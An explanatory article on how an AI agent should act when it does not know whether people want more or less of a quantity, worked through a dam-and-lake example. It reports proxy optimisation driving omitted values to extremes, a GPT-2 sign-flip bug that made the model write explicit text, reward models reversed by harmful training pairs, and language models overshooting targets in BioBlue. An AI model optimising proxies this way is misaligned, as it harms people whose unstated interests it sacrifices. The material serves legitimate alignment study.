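# How an AI agent should treat a quantity when it does not know whether people want more or less of it

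## What does it mean not to know whether people want more or less of something?

A machine that pursues an objective also changes things the objective leaves out. For example, a program that runs a dam to sell electricity also sets the level of the lake behind the dam. People who live on the shore may want the lake higher, lower, or just where it is, and the program's instructions may not indicate which. There is no agreed name for the question of what the program should do about the lake. Relevant research comes from value learning (how a machine can infer what people want), the theory of decisions under uncertainty, and attempts to limit side effects, which are changes a machine causes that are not part of its task.

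### Agents that score outcomes

In AI, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (1995) sorts agents by how they choose what to do, using an automated taxi as the example. A simple reflex agent follows fixed rules, such as braking when the car in front brakes. A goal-based agent looks ahead and picks actions that will get the passenger to the address. But many routes lead there, and the goal doesn't rank them. A utility-based agent has a utility function, which gives every state of the world a number, so it can prefer a quicker or safer route and work out how much speed to give up for how much safety.

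The agent can also use the numbers when outcomes are uncertain. It calculates an action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adding up the results. Suppose the motorway gives the taxi a 0.8 chance of catching the passenger's flight, worth 10, and a 0.2 chance of missing it, worth 0. The expected utility of the motorway is 8. A bumpy back road is the better choice if it is certain to get there in time and that outcome is worth 9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes preferring the option with the highest expected value as the orthodox rule.

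*Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.1* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023) gives the usual way to assign utilities to outcomes when an agent's preferences meet a handful of consistency conditions. The utility of an outcome is the probability p at which the agent would be equally happy with that outcome and with a gamble that gives the best possible outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. This requires knowing which outcomes are best and worst, which is no problem when the agent consults its own preferences but is a substantial requirement when the preferences are somebody else's.

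An agent that acts many times usually receives its utility as a series of rewards, one number at each step. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state the agent might be in. *Decision Processes*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, gives the example of Sam, who must decide each weekend whether to party or relax. Sam enjoys partying more than relaxing, both when healthy (a reward of 10 against 7) and when sick (2 against 0). But partying gives a healthy Sam a 0.3 chance of getting sick, and a sick Sam has only a 0.1 chance of recovering after partying, against 0.5 after relaxing. If each weekend counts for 0.8 as much as the one before it, the best policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick. For a sick Sam, relaxing is worth 23.81 over the long run and partying 22.0, although partying gives a higher reward that weekend.

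### Quantity, direction and weight

A quantity here is a measurable feature of the world that can take any real value in some range, such as the temperature of the taxi's cabin or the noise of its engine. Its direction at a given level is whether people would be better off with more or less of it. Its weight, θ, is how much one more unit adds to people's utility. If the cabin is at 15°C and one more degree would raise the passenger's utility by 2, then θ = +2 and the direction is up. If one more decibel of engine noise would lower the passenger's utility by 0.5, then θ = −0.5 and the direction is down.

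*Properties of Preferences*, a set of economics lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin, explains that a utility function u represents the same preferences over sure outcomes as u + 5, 30u, or any other strictly increasing transformation of u. Such a transformation can change the size of θ but not its sign. The size matters when the agent has to trade one quantity against another, because the choice then depends on the ratio of the two weights.

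In their textbook, Poole and Mackworth write the utility of an outcome with several features as a weighted sum, which is legitimate if the gain from changing one feature does not depend on the others. They score each feature from 0 at its worst value to 1 at its best, so the labels "best" and "worst" set the direction before anyone assigns a weight. The weights add up to 1 and give only the relative importance of the features. To find a feature's weight, one subtracts the utility of the outcome with its worst value from the utility of the outcome with its best. Somebody who had the labels the wrong way round would get a negative number. The weight θ differs from these weights because it represents both importance, by its size, and direction, by its sign.

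The taxi's designers decided just as early whether each quantity should go up or down. Russell and Norvig's list of desirable qualities for the taxi includes minimizing fuel consumption, trip time and traffic violations, and maximizing safety, comfort and profits. Nobody would dispute those directions for a taxi. Cabin temperature is not on the list, and it would make no sense to minimize or maximize it.

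A quantity can also be missing from the description of outcomes. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's requirement that a description of the objects of preference include "everything that matters to the agent". If the dam program describes outcomes only by the electricity sold, the lake has no θ, known or unknown. Whether people want the lake higher or lower becomes a question only once the description includes its level.

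### Why economists assume that more is better

The standard approach in economics is to assume which direction people prefer. Consumer theory deals with bundles, which are lists of how much of each good a person has. *Properties of Preferences* defines preferences as monotone if more of every good makes the person strictly better off, and as strongly monotone if more of any one good is enough, provided there is no less of the others. A weaker condition, local non-satiation, requires only that there is always another bundle, however close to the current one, that the person strictly prefers. This guarantees that some small change would be an improvement, but doesn't identify which change.

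Economists assume these things mostly to make the theory work. Local non-satiation is the weakest assumption that guarantees that consumers spend their whole budget, which simplifies the mathematics considerably. It also makes the theory testable, because without it an economist could explain any purchase by supposing that the buyer was indifferent between everything and chose at random. In *Chapter 1, Consumer Theory*, a reply to a question about the axiom, Jehle (2002) explains that the purpose is to assume as little as possible about preferences while ensuring that the chosen bundle lies on the budget line and not inside it. His example of preferences that the axiom excludes is u(x, y) = −(x + y), which describes someone who regards both goods as nuisances and does best with none of either.

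The assumption that more is better is therefore a modelling tool, not a finding about what people like. Economists know that some things are bads. They handle pollution by counting its absence as the good, so that more is better again. This works, but only if someone already knows that pollution is a bad. With the lake, the good might be metres of water or metres of dry shore, and the agent doesn't know which.

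Relabelling also doesn't help with quantities that people want at some middle level. A person in a room at 12°C wants it warmer, and the same person at 32°C wants it cooler. For these quantities, whether people want more or less depends on how much there is already. Even money can be like this. *Preferences and Utility*, from an earlier edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, describes a child called Chris who does not want more than $60, because of the worry of losing it and the risk of extortion by a sibling. Chris is not irrational, since the axioms of rational preference put no condition on the shape of a utility function. The axiom called monotonicity requires only that an agent prefer a larger probability of the better outcome to a smaller one, so Chris can satisfy it without wanting more than $60.

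### Four situations that are easy to confuse

The statement that the dam program "has no instructions about the lake level" could describe any of four situations.

Nobody may care about the lake, perhaps because the valley is empty and no one visits. Then θ = 0, and the program can ignore the lake. Poole and Mackworth open their lecture with Alice telling the Cheshire Cat that she doesn't much care where she gets to, and the Cat answering that it then doesn't matter which way she goes.

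People may also care a great deal about the quantity when the program does not know whether they want more or less of it. Then θ is certainly not zero, but it could be positive or negative. If +1 and −1 are equally likely, their average is 0, the same value θ would have if people were indifferent. A program that stored only its average guess about θ therefore could not distinguish a lake that matters to no one from one that matters to everyone in the valley, where a large change will do people a lot of good or a lot of harm.

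People may instead want a middle level, a preference that economists call single-peaked. This need not involve any uncertainty. A heating system that knows the occupants want 20°C knows the direction at every temperature, up when the room is colder than that and down when it is warmer. But suppose the room is at 19°C and the occupants want either 17°C or 22°C. Now the system does not know whether to heat or cool, and its ignorance of the best level has turned into ignorance of the direction. For many everyday quantities this is probably how the ignorance comes about. (The middle can also be the worst place to be. The Wisconsin notes observe that someone choosing dinner may like steak or sushi but not a mixture, and a valley might do well with a full lake or with dry farmland and badly with a mud flat.)

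In the remaining case, the program knows the direction but not what its own action will do. For example, it may know that the residents want the lake higher but not whether opening a gate upstream will raise the lake or divert the river around it. This resembles not knowing the direction, since in both cases the action might help or hurt, but the formal models separate the two. The standard model in *Decision Processes* consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and the action, and the reward. Doubt about the gate belongs in the probabilities, and textbook methods handle it routinely by averaging over the states that might result, whereas doubt about θ belongs in the reward, which those methods take as given. The two doubts also require different evidence, since a gauge on the shore can show whether the gate raised the water but not whether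 the residents are glad of it.

### The lake in numbers

The lake is 50 metres deep. A utility-based agent controls the dam and can set the depth anywhere from 0 to 60 metres. The change from the present depth, x, can therefore range from −50 (an empty lake) to +10 (a full one).

The agent's task is to sell hydropower, and it earns 0.1 for every metre it draws the lake down. Raising the lake means holding back water it could have used to generate power, so it loses 0.1 for every metre of rise. The task is therefore worth −0.1x, where x is the lake's rise in metres.

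The residents gain θ for every metre the lake rises and lose θ for every metre it falls. They might want more water for their boats and wells, in which case θ = +1. They might want less, because it floods their cellars and covers good farmland, and then θ = −1. The agent has nothing to go on and gives each possibility a probability of one half. Counting both the task and the residents, a change of x is worth

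U(x) = −0.1x + θx.

The example assumes that money and the residents' welfare can be measured on one scale, which is hard to do in practice. On that scale, the lake's level matters ten times as much for the residents' welfare as for the task.

| What the agent does | x | From the task | Total if θ = +1 | Total if θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empties the lake | −50 | +5 | −45 | +55 |
| Leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
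| Fills it | +10 | −1 | +9 | −11 |

The straight lines keep the arithmetic easy but make the example less realistic. Residents with θ = −1 keep gaining until the lake is dry, which few real communities with wet cellars would want. The range also extends five times as far below the present level as above it, so the agent can do far more good or harm by lowering the lake than by raising it. Both possibilities give the present level a value of zero, which is a choice of starting point rather than something the agent learned.

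The agent has to choose some x, because leaving the water at 50 metres is also an option, the one with x = 0. Poole and Mackworth remark in their slides that doing nothing is often an action. The agent must either choose x without knowing θ or find a way to learn θ first.

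## What goes wrong when an agent assumes a direction or ignores the quantity?

The program that runs the dam can harm the residents without any mistaken belief about them if its objective leaves out the lake. A program that does take the lake into account can still fail by getting the sign of θ wrong or by continuing past the level at which people have had enough.

### Leaving the lake out

Suppose the agent's only instruction is to earn revenue. It then maximises −0.1x, which is largest at x = −50, so it drains the lake for a gain of 5. If the residents wanted more water, they lose 50. If they wanted less, they gain 50, but only by luck. (An agent that counts the residents but thinks θ = +1 and θ = −1 equally likely also drains the lake, because the two possibilities cancel in its average.)

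The size of the payment doesn't affect this choice. If each metre of water earned 0.0001 instead of 0.1, the agent would still empty the lake, for a total gain of 0.005. If the electricity grid paid the dam to store water, the agent would fill the lake instead.

Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can change, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result. Russell compared this to King Midas, whose wish was granted exactly as he stated it, with results he did not want.

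This happens often but not always. It happens only if the agent's actions affect the omitted variable and moving that variable further always helps the objective, if only a little. The lake meets both conditions. But suppose the turbines lost pressure as the water fell, so that drawing the lake down by d metres earned 0.1d − 0.002d². Revenue would then peak at d = 25, and the agent would stop with half the lake left. That is less extreme, but the stopping point still depends on the turbines, not on what the residents want. If the lake had no effect on revenue at all, the agent would have no reason to prefer any level, and the outcome would depend on incidental details of its programming.

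### How bad can an omission get?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied this question with a model of a human who wants the world improved and a robot that does the work. The model has five premises:

1. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, which cover everything the human cares about.
2. Resources are limited. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't go.
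3. The human's utility, U, is continuous and rises with every attribute.
4. The robot maximises a proxy, an objective that depends on fewer than L of the attributes and rises with each of those.
5. The robot moves the world continuously through feasible states, and in the long run it pushes the proxy as high as it can go. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot works.

The paper's example is a website that ranks posts. The four attributes are advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

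Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and revenue and engagement start at 1 while the other two attributes start at 7, which gives a utility of 16. As the robot moves resources towards revenue and engagement, utility at first rises, reaching 20 if all four attributes meet at 5. Somebody who checked on the website during this early period would have concluded that the proxy was working. But the robot keeps going because the proxy can still increase. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two attributes at zero, and utility has fallen to about 14.1.

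Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final. They point out that this outcome need not be bad, since that depends on how much people lose as those attributes fall.

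The main theorem assumes that, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Under this condition, optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings utility down to u or below, however low u is, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

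If the set of states with utility at least u is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can again lower an omitted attribute slightly and raise one in the proxy, which gives a higher score. The highest-scoring states must therefore lie outside the set, where utility is below u. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that the robot can push to its limit while utility keeps returning to u or better.

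Diminishing returns are one reason to expect the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources this uses up. The set is compact if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and every attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources per unit. Under those conditions, the robot keeps increasing what people already have plenty of by reducing what they are running short of.

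### The theorem without known directions

The model assumes that utility rises with every attribute, so every direction is known and every θ is positive. When the direction is known, one can relabel a bad as a good, but the relabelled quantity must also satisfy the premise about resources. "Metres of water" works for the lake if θ = +1, because people want more water and more water costs revenue. If θ = −1, people want more dry shore, which costs no revenue because the agent produces it as it earns money. Together, the premises about resources and utility amount to assuming that everything people want more of takes resources to provide.

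If θ can instead have either sign, the result about floors still holds, because its proof uses only the proxy and the limit on resources. The agent still pushes each omitted quantity to whichever extreme frees resources for the task. But we can no longer conclude that people will dislike that extreme, since residents with θ = −1 would welcome an empty lake.

The main theorem also still holds in part, because its proof that the proxy eventually does harm never uses the premise that utility rises with every attribute. The proof uses compactness, which is now the source of information about direction. Lowering an omitted attribute is always feasible until it reaches its floor, so the compactness condition can hold only if lowering the attribute far enough would reduce utility below any chosen level u.

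Residents with a favourite lake level meet this condition if their losses keep growing as the water moves away from that level, and grow faster than the dam's revenue. The theorem applies to them even when nobody knows their favourite level, but not to residents who keep gaining as the water falls. So an incomplete objective is still sure to do harm in the long run when people want a middle level and the floor is low enough, but it may do good when people want less of something that is easy to get rid of.

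Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The robot could keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, which works whether people want more or less of each one but is hard when the list of attributes is long and unknown. Or the human could revise the proxy at regular intervals. If the robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, the human's safest choice is to switch the robot off immediately, which achieves nothing. If the robot never wastes resources this way, the human can guarantee an improvement by putting the attributes with the highest sensitivity in the proxy and revising it before the world has changed much. Only the human needs to know whether more or less of each attribute is better for this to work.

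### A reversed sign

An objective can also have the wrong sign, even if it includes everything people care about. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how this happened at OpenAI. The researchers showed people a passage from a book and four possible continuations, and asked them to choose the most positive and happy one. They used the answers to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a text. Then they trained the language model GPT-2 to write continuations with a high predicted rating.

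A language model trained only for high ratings can drift into strange text, so the researchers also subtracted a penalty for departing from the way the original model wrote. With the penalty, the ideal result is to produce a continuation y with probability proportional to

ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where ρ(y) is its probability under the original model, r(y) is its predicted rating, and β is the strength of the penalty. Take two continuations that the original model would write equally often, with ratings of +2 and −2. If β = 1, the trained model should favour the better one by about 55 to 1.

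While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model optimised for negative ratings while staying close to natural language. In the formula, only r(y) changes, to −r(y), so the 55 to 1 ratio now favours the worse continuation.

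The instructions had told the raters to rate sexually explicit text very low. The model quickly learned to write only such text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and found out when it ended. They suggested letting every rater halt training, much as a Toyota worker can pull a cord to stop the assembly line.

The same error at the dam gives these results:

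| What the agent maximises | If the residents want more water (θ = +1) | If they want less (θ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| The task and the residents' welfare | Fills the lake: +9 | Empties it: +55 |
| The task alone | Empties it: −45 | Empties it: +55 |
| The task and the residents' welfare with θ reversed | Fails by emptying it: −45 | Fails by filling it: −11 |

An agent that ignores the residents does what is worst for them only if that happens to serve its task, whereas an agent with a reversed θ does it in both cases, giving up revenue when the residents want less water. The difference grows with the number of quantities. If there are ten quantities and each has two extremes, there are 1,024 combinations. An agent that ignores all ten picks the combination that suits its task, which is unlikely to be the worst one for people. An agent that has all ten weights right but reverses the sign of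 their sum will pick the worst one whenever people's welfare outweighs the task in its objective. The GPT-2 bug did so much damage because the reward model had correctly learned what people disliked.

An agent can also learn the wrong direction from its training data. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes reversed labels as ubiquitous in the human judgements that developers use to train language models. Random reversals do limited harm. If 70% of people prefer A to B and a random 20% of labels are reversed, 62% of the labels still favour A, so the agent learns the right direction but underestimates the strength of the preference. Reversals that cluster on one kind of question are worse, because they could outnumber the correct labels there. Xu and colleagues propose a method that lets the probability of a reversal vary between comparisons.

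Bad training data can also reverse a reward model's preferences far outside the subject of that data, even without a bug in the code. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that training a state-of-the-art reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one subject area reversed its preferences in seven other areas as well. Narrow training of any kind pushed the model's representations of sound and harmful answers closer together. Harmful data then moved the harmful answers to the side that receives positive scores. The harmful examples were part of the experiment, so the result doesn't show how often this happens by accident.

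### Keeping a design away from its opposite

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already discussed what a reversed sign might do in a much more powerful system in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a page last edited in December 2017. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad abilities comparable to or beyond a human's, and he uses "hyperexistential risk" for outcomes worse than everyone's quick death. If such a machine contained an exact description of human values, V, a machine that maximised −V would have almost the same design but would bring about the worst outcome that V can describe. Yudkowsky argues that designers should keep any machine they build so different from one that maximises −V that a single error, such as a cosmic ray flipping one bit, could not turn it into one.

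As a simple patch, he considers having the machine maximise U = V + W, where W rates some harmless event as the worst thing that could happen. His example is a piece of paper appearing with a particular long number written on it. If U's sign flipped, the machine would fill the universe with such pieces of paper, and everyone would die but suffer nothing worse.

Yudkowsky thinks the patch would fail in a machine able to design its own successor. The machine would notice that the event is likely only because W includes it, and that it could best prevent the event by leaving W out of the successor. The patch also protects only against an error that reverses the whole sum. If the error reversed V alone, the machine would maximise −V + W, and W would no longer divert it from minimising V.

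Yudkowsky would prefer not to give an early AGI a full description of human values, especially the parts that distinguish death from outcomes worse than death. The machine would have a limited task and would avoid all effects on the world except those its operators had approved. People who labelled examples for it could give every terrible outcome the same label, "bad". Reversing the sign would then not direct the machine to anything worse than death, because it would lack the information needed to find such an outcome. He concludes that learning human values in general should not be the goal of an early AGI.

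One objection is that almost any useful device is close to a harmful or useless one. Yudkowsky himself mentions that a calculator that answers 34 for 17 + 17 is very similar to one that answers −34, and that people deal with this by preventing errors rather than redesigning calculators. He accepts that preventing errors may be the best we can do about ordinary catastrophes too, since any machine powerful enough to save the world could also destroy it. He makes an exception for outcomes worse than death because they are so bad that even tiny probabilities matter, and because he expects very few designs to lead to them, which should make them easier to avoid.

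An exact reversal may be unlikely, since most errors in a complicated program simply break it. The GPT-2 bug would usually have produced gibberish if it had flipped only the reward. A complete reversal is also easy to notice in the model's output, but the people rating GPT-2's output had no way to stop the training, and the researchers who could have stopped it were asleep. Testing before release also doesn't protect against an error that occurs afterwards.

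An agent with no θ can't have θ reversed, but it also drains the lake for a gain of 5. Yudkowsky's design avoids this only because it has a separate rule against unapproved effects, so the residents' safety depends on how well that rule works. The proposal is a reason not to store more about people's worst fears than the task requires, but it doesn't help an agent find out whether the residents want the lake higher or lower.

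### Right only up to a point

An agent can also go wrong when it is right about the direction at the present level. Suppose the residents want the lake 4 metres higher. They gain 1 for every metre up to that level and lose 1 for every metre beyond it. At today's level θ is +1, and a survey of the residents would confirm it. An agent that assumes θ = +1 at every level fills the lake and expects a total of +9. Instead, the residents gain 4 and then lose 6, and the task loses 1, so the total is −3. Stopping at 4 metres would have given +3.6.

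The obvious remedy is to tell the agent the target level, and *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could keep to one. In the simplest task, the model managed a number representing the state of a body, with a target of 100. At each of 100 steps, it chose how much food to consume, which raised the number, and then a random change moved the number up or down. The model could not choose a negative amount, so when the number was too high it had to consume nothing and wait. After each step, it saw the new state and a reward that fell when the number moved too far from the target in either direction. Each model did each task ten times.

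Both models mostly succeeded when they had to keep one number near its target. They did much worse with two, although the numbers were independent and food was unlimited. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both numbers close to their targets for 41 steps, then began to consume too much for one of them, which ended 227 above its target. In another run, it consumed 15 units for one number at step 31, then 20, then 25, and kept raising the amount at nearly every step until it reached 325 units per step. That number ended 10,978 above its target of 100, while the other ended 3 above.

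A related task had no target level. At each step, the model had up to 10 units to divide between two goals. Each additional unit for a goal earned less than the one before, so an even split was best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started near an even split, but from step 11 it gave everything to one goal and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Adding a sentence about the benefit of balance to the instructions improved the results but did not eliminate the failures. Even with it, GPT-4o mini finished one run with totals of 1,105 and 125.

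Pihlakas and Kuriakose published the logs, but chose to illustrate the kinds of failure instead of giving failure rates. In an earlier summary, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that some runs went well to the end, and that models that went wrong usually did not recover. These results establish that the failures occur, but not how common they are.

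The cause is also uncertain. One hypothesis is that the models default to assuming that more is always better, perhaps because their training rewarded that. Another is that they imitate their own recent moves. The run in which consumption went 15, 20, 25 fits the imitation hypothesis well, because a text predictor would tend to continue a number sequence. It fits less well with reward maximisation, since the rewards penalised the excess. A later abstract of *BioBlue* favours imitation but leaves open why the failure appears only when there are several objectives. The models didn't need to see their earlier moves to do the task, and the researchers included them mainly to expose such weaknesses. Repeating the runs without that history would test the imitation hypothesis directly.

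Both models are small and date from 2024, and the study's February 2026 revision still covers only those two, so we can't infer from it whether today's models fail in the same way. Larger models of that period did have trouble with long tasks. Pihlakas and colleagues cite *Vending-Bench*, by Backlund and Petersson, in which language models ran a simulated vending machine business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went off course, for example because it misread delivery schedules or forgot orders. Those are failures to keep track of a business over time, which is different from pushing a quantity past its target.

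## How can an agent represent uncertainty about direction?

An agent that doesn't know whether people want more or less of a quantity can assign probabilities to several hypotheses about what they want. It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility across those hypotheses. Each hypothesis needs a utility function that covers every level the agent could choose, so whoever writes the hypotheses has to specify the function's shape as well as its direction. For example, people's welfare might rise linearly with the quantity, or rise to a peak and then fall.

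### Straight lines

In the lake example, each hypothesis is a straight line: the residents gain θ for every metre of rise, and θ is either +1 or −1. The expected value of changing the level by x is

E[U(x)] = −0.1x + E[θ]x = (E[θ] − 0.1)x.

The unknown weight affects the agent's choice only through its mean, E[θ]. At even odds the mean is 0, which leaves −0.1x, so the agent drains the lake as if nobody cared about it. The expected gain is 5, although the result will be either −45 or +55. Raising the stakes doesn't make the agent more careful. If θ were +1,000 or −1,000, it would still drain the lake for the same expected gain, although the result would be either −49,995 or +50,005.

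A straight line has no peak, so the agent always goes to one end of the range. It fills the lake if the mean weight is above 0.1 and empties it if the mean is below 0.1. With a 54% chance that θ = +1, the mean is 0.08 and the agent empties the lake. With a 56% chance, the mean is 0.12 and the agent fills it, so a difference of two percentage points changes the water level by 60 metres.

The same thing happens in machine learning when an agent divides its confidence among several moral theories. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) considers an agent that learns from rewards and whose goal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, the average strength of the reasons for an action under each theory, weighted by the theory's probability. Ordinary training methods can do this with a single reward function, the probability-weighted sum of the theories' scores. An agent trained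 on that sum behaves just like one that is certain of the average.

An agent that maximizes expected value doesn't always act on the more likely direction. Suppose there is a 90% chance that θ = +1 and a 10% chance that θ = −20, perhaps because high water might be undermining the houses. The mean is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so the agent drains the lake. This leaves a total of −45 if θ = +1 and +1,005 if θ = −20, for an expected value of +60. Filling the lake would bring +9 or −201, for an expected value of −12.

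Philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory dominates an agent's behaviour even though the agent has little confidence in it. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem mathematically and proposes two rules that avoid it. Under the first, the agent picks the action with the highest median score across the theories. Under the second, it discards the most extreme scores before taking the mean. An agent using the median rule would fill the lake, because it gives θ = +1 a probability of 90%.

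Whether that is an improvement depends on where the −20 came from. Ignoring a one-in-ten chance of losing the houses is reckless if an engineer has found cracks in the foundations, but draining the lake would be foolish if somebody just guessed a large number. The averaging rule gives the same result in both cases, and so does the median.

### A best level somewhere

Suppose instead that the residents have a favourite level, m metres above or below today's, and that their losses grow with the square of the distance from it:

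U(x) = −k(x − m)² − 0.1x.

Here k controls how quickly things get worse. The agent doesn't know m, but it has a mean estimate μ with variance σ². The average of (x − m)² is (x − μ)² + σ², so

E[U(x)] = −k(x − μ)² − kσ² − 0.1x.

The variance appears only in the term kσ², which is the same for every x and so can't affect the choice. Setting the slope to zero gives the best change in level:

x* = μ − 0.1/(2k).

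If μ = 0 and k = 0.05, the agent lowers the lake by 1 metre, whether the favourite level is 1 metre or 10 metres away on an unknown side. It expects a worse result in the second case because kσ² is 5 instead of 0.05, but choosing a different x would not reduce this term.

This agent can be just as ignorant about direction as the one that drained the lake. At today's level, the residents' utility changes at a rate of 2·k·m per extra metre of water. If m is equally likely to be +10 or −10, that rate is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the same weights and odds as before. But here the weights change as the water falls. If the residents wanted more water, each metre lost hurts more than the one before, and if they wanted less, each metre lost helps less than the one before. Once the lake is 1 metre lower, the two possible weights are +1.1 and −0.9. Their mean is +0.1, which exactly cancels the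 revenue from drawing off more water, so the agent stops.

How far the agent lowers the lake depends on k. With k = 0.005 it would lower the lake by 10 metres, and with k = 0.001 it would drain the lake after all. The result also depends on whether people would feel more strongly under one hypothesis than the other. Suppose the residents would mind departures from −10 (k = 0.15) three times as much as departures from +10 (k = 0.05). The agent then lowers the lake by 5.5 metres, because the hypothesis with more at stake has more influence on its choice.

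### The possibility that nobody cares

The agent might also suspect that the level doesn't matter to anyone. Under the straight-line model, this possibility shrinks the mean weight towards zero, which makes revenue more likely to determine the agent's choice. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody cares, an 8% chance that θ = +1 and a 2% chance that θ = −1. The mean weight is then 0.06, which is below 0.1, so the agent drains the lake even though people, if they care at all, are four times as likely to want more water as less.

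With a favourite level, the possibility of indifference matters less. If q is the probability that nobody cares, the best choice becomes

x* = μ − 0.1/(2k(1 − q)).

With μ = 0 and k = 0.05 again, the agent lowers the lake by 2 metres if q is 50% and by 10 metres if q is 90%. It drains the lake only when q reaches 98%. Two opposite straight-line hypotheses cancel if they are equally likely, so together they have the same effect as indifference. The agent therefore also lowers the lake by 2 metres if it assigns 50% probability to a favourite level and 25% to each straight line.

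The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong built a larger mixture of this kind in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). He imagines an agent that knows all the variables that might matter but not which of them do. He sorts the variables into three main categories:

- Valuable variables add the same amount of utility for every extra unit.
- Necessary variables, such as the existence of conscious minds, wipe out the value of everything in the first category if they fall below zero.
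- Disastrous variables, such as suffering measured on a scale where negative numbers are bad, contribute −e^(−v), a loss that grows explosively as v falls.

The agent averages over every possible choice of which variables matter. Armstrong finds that being wrong about how many matter does little harm, since this mostly rescales parts of the total. Putting a variable in the wrong category is much worse. If a necessary variable is missing from its category, the agent may sacrifice it completely to gain more of something else.

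The categories already contain directions, since more of a valuable variable is always better. To represent an unknown direction, one has to enter the lake twice, once as x and once as −x. (Armstrong does something similar to keep a variable within a range, entering its distance from each end.) If both entries are in the valuable category, they cancel and the agent drains the lake. If both are in the disastrous category, with even odds on which one matters, the expected value is

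−½e^(−x) − ½e^(x) − 0.1x,

which is highest at about x = −0.1. The agent lowers the lake by 10 centimetres.

| How people's welfare changes with the level | The two hypotheses, at even odds | What the agent does | Expected gain over leaving the lake alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | θ = +1 or −1 at every level | Lowers it 50 m | 5 |
| Loses 1 for each metre away from the best level | Best level +10 or −10 | Lowers it 10 m | 1 |
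| Loses 0.05 times the square of the distance | Best level +10 or −10 | Lowers it 1 m | 0.05 |
| Loses explosively in one direction | Disaster if the lake falls, or if it rises | Lowers it 0.1 m | 0.005 |

At today's level, θ is +1 or −1 at even odds in every row, so all four agents know equally little about the direction. The agent holds back only if moving the water the wrong way harms people more than moving it the right way would help them. That asymmetry is an assumption about the shape of people's preferences and doesn't follow from uncertainty alone.

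The second row also shows that the spread of m can matter when losses don't grow with the square of the distance. Between −10 and +10, every metre the agent draws off brings the water closer to one possible best level and further from the other by the same amount. Only revenue then affects the choice, so the agent lowers the lake to −10. If the candidates were −20 and +20, it would lower the lake by 20 metres.

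### When is it right to act on a best guess?

Armstrong (2019) argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* that an agent is sometimes right to ignore half of what people might want because the other half is slightly more probable. This behaviour looks like a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become a poor guide once somebody tries to maximise it.

His example is a robot that can move one square left or right each turn, or stay put. Under one hypothesis it earns 1 for each turn it spends on the left-hand square, and under the other it earns 1 for each turn on the right-hand square. The robot thinks the first hypothesis 50.1% likely and can't learn any more. Its best plan is to go left and stay there forever. Moving back and forth would treat the two hypotheses more evenly, but the robot would spend half its time on the middle square, earning nothing under either.

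Armstrong adds that someone who cared only about the right-hand square should accept this plan before finding out which hypothesis the robot would consider more likely. If the robot were equally likely to favor either hypothesis, the plan would give this person a 50% chance of the full reward every turn. Going back and forth would put the robot on the right-hand square only a quarter of the time.

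This argument fits the lake less well, because the wrong choice there does damage, whereas in the robot's world it only earns nothing. Suppose the straight-line agent fills the lake if more water is the likelier wish and drains it otherwise, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Residents who want more water then have an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 50, an average loss of 20, so they would rather the agent left the lake alone. Residents who want less water gain 20 on average and would be happy with the plan. Maximising the average can still be the best policy overall, but the agent can't justify it by saying that everyone would have agreed beforehand.

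Armstrong thinks we should not be too afraid of Goodhart's law if four conditions hold:

1. The agent maximises the probability-weighted mixture of the hypotheses, not just the likeliest one.
2. The right utility function is among the hypotheses, and the agent's method of learning doesn't give it an unduly low probability.
3. The hypotheses share a common scale.
4. If people's preferences have diminishing returns, the hypotheses include them.

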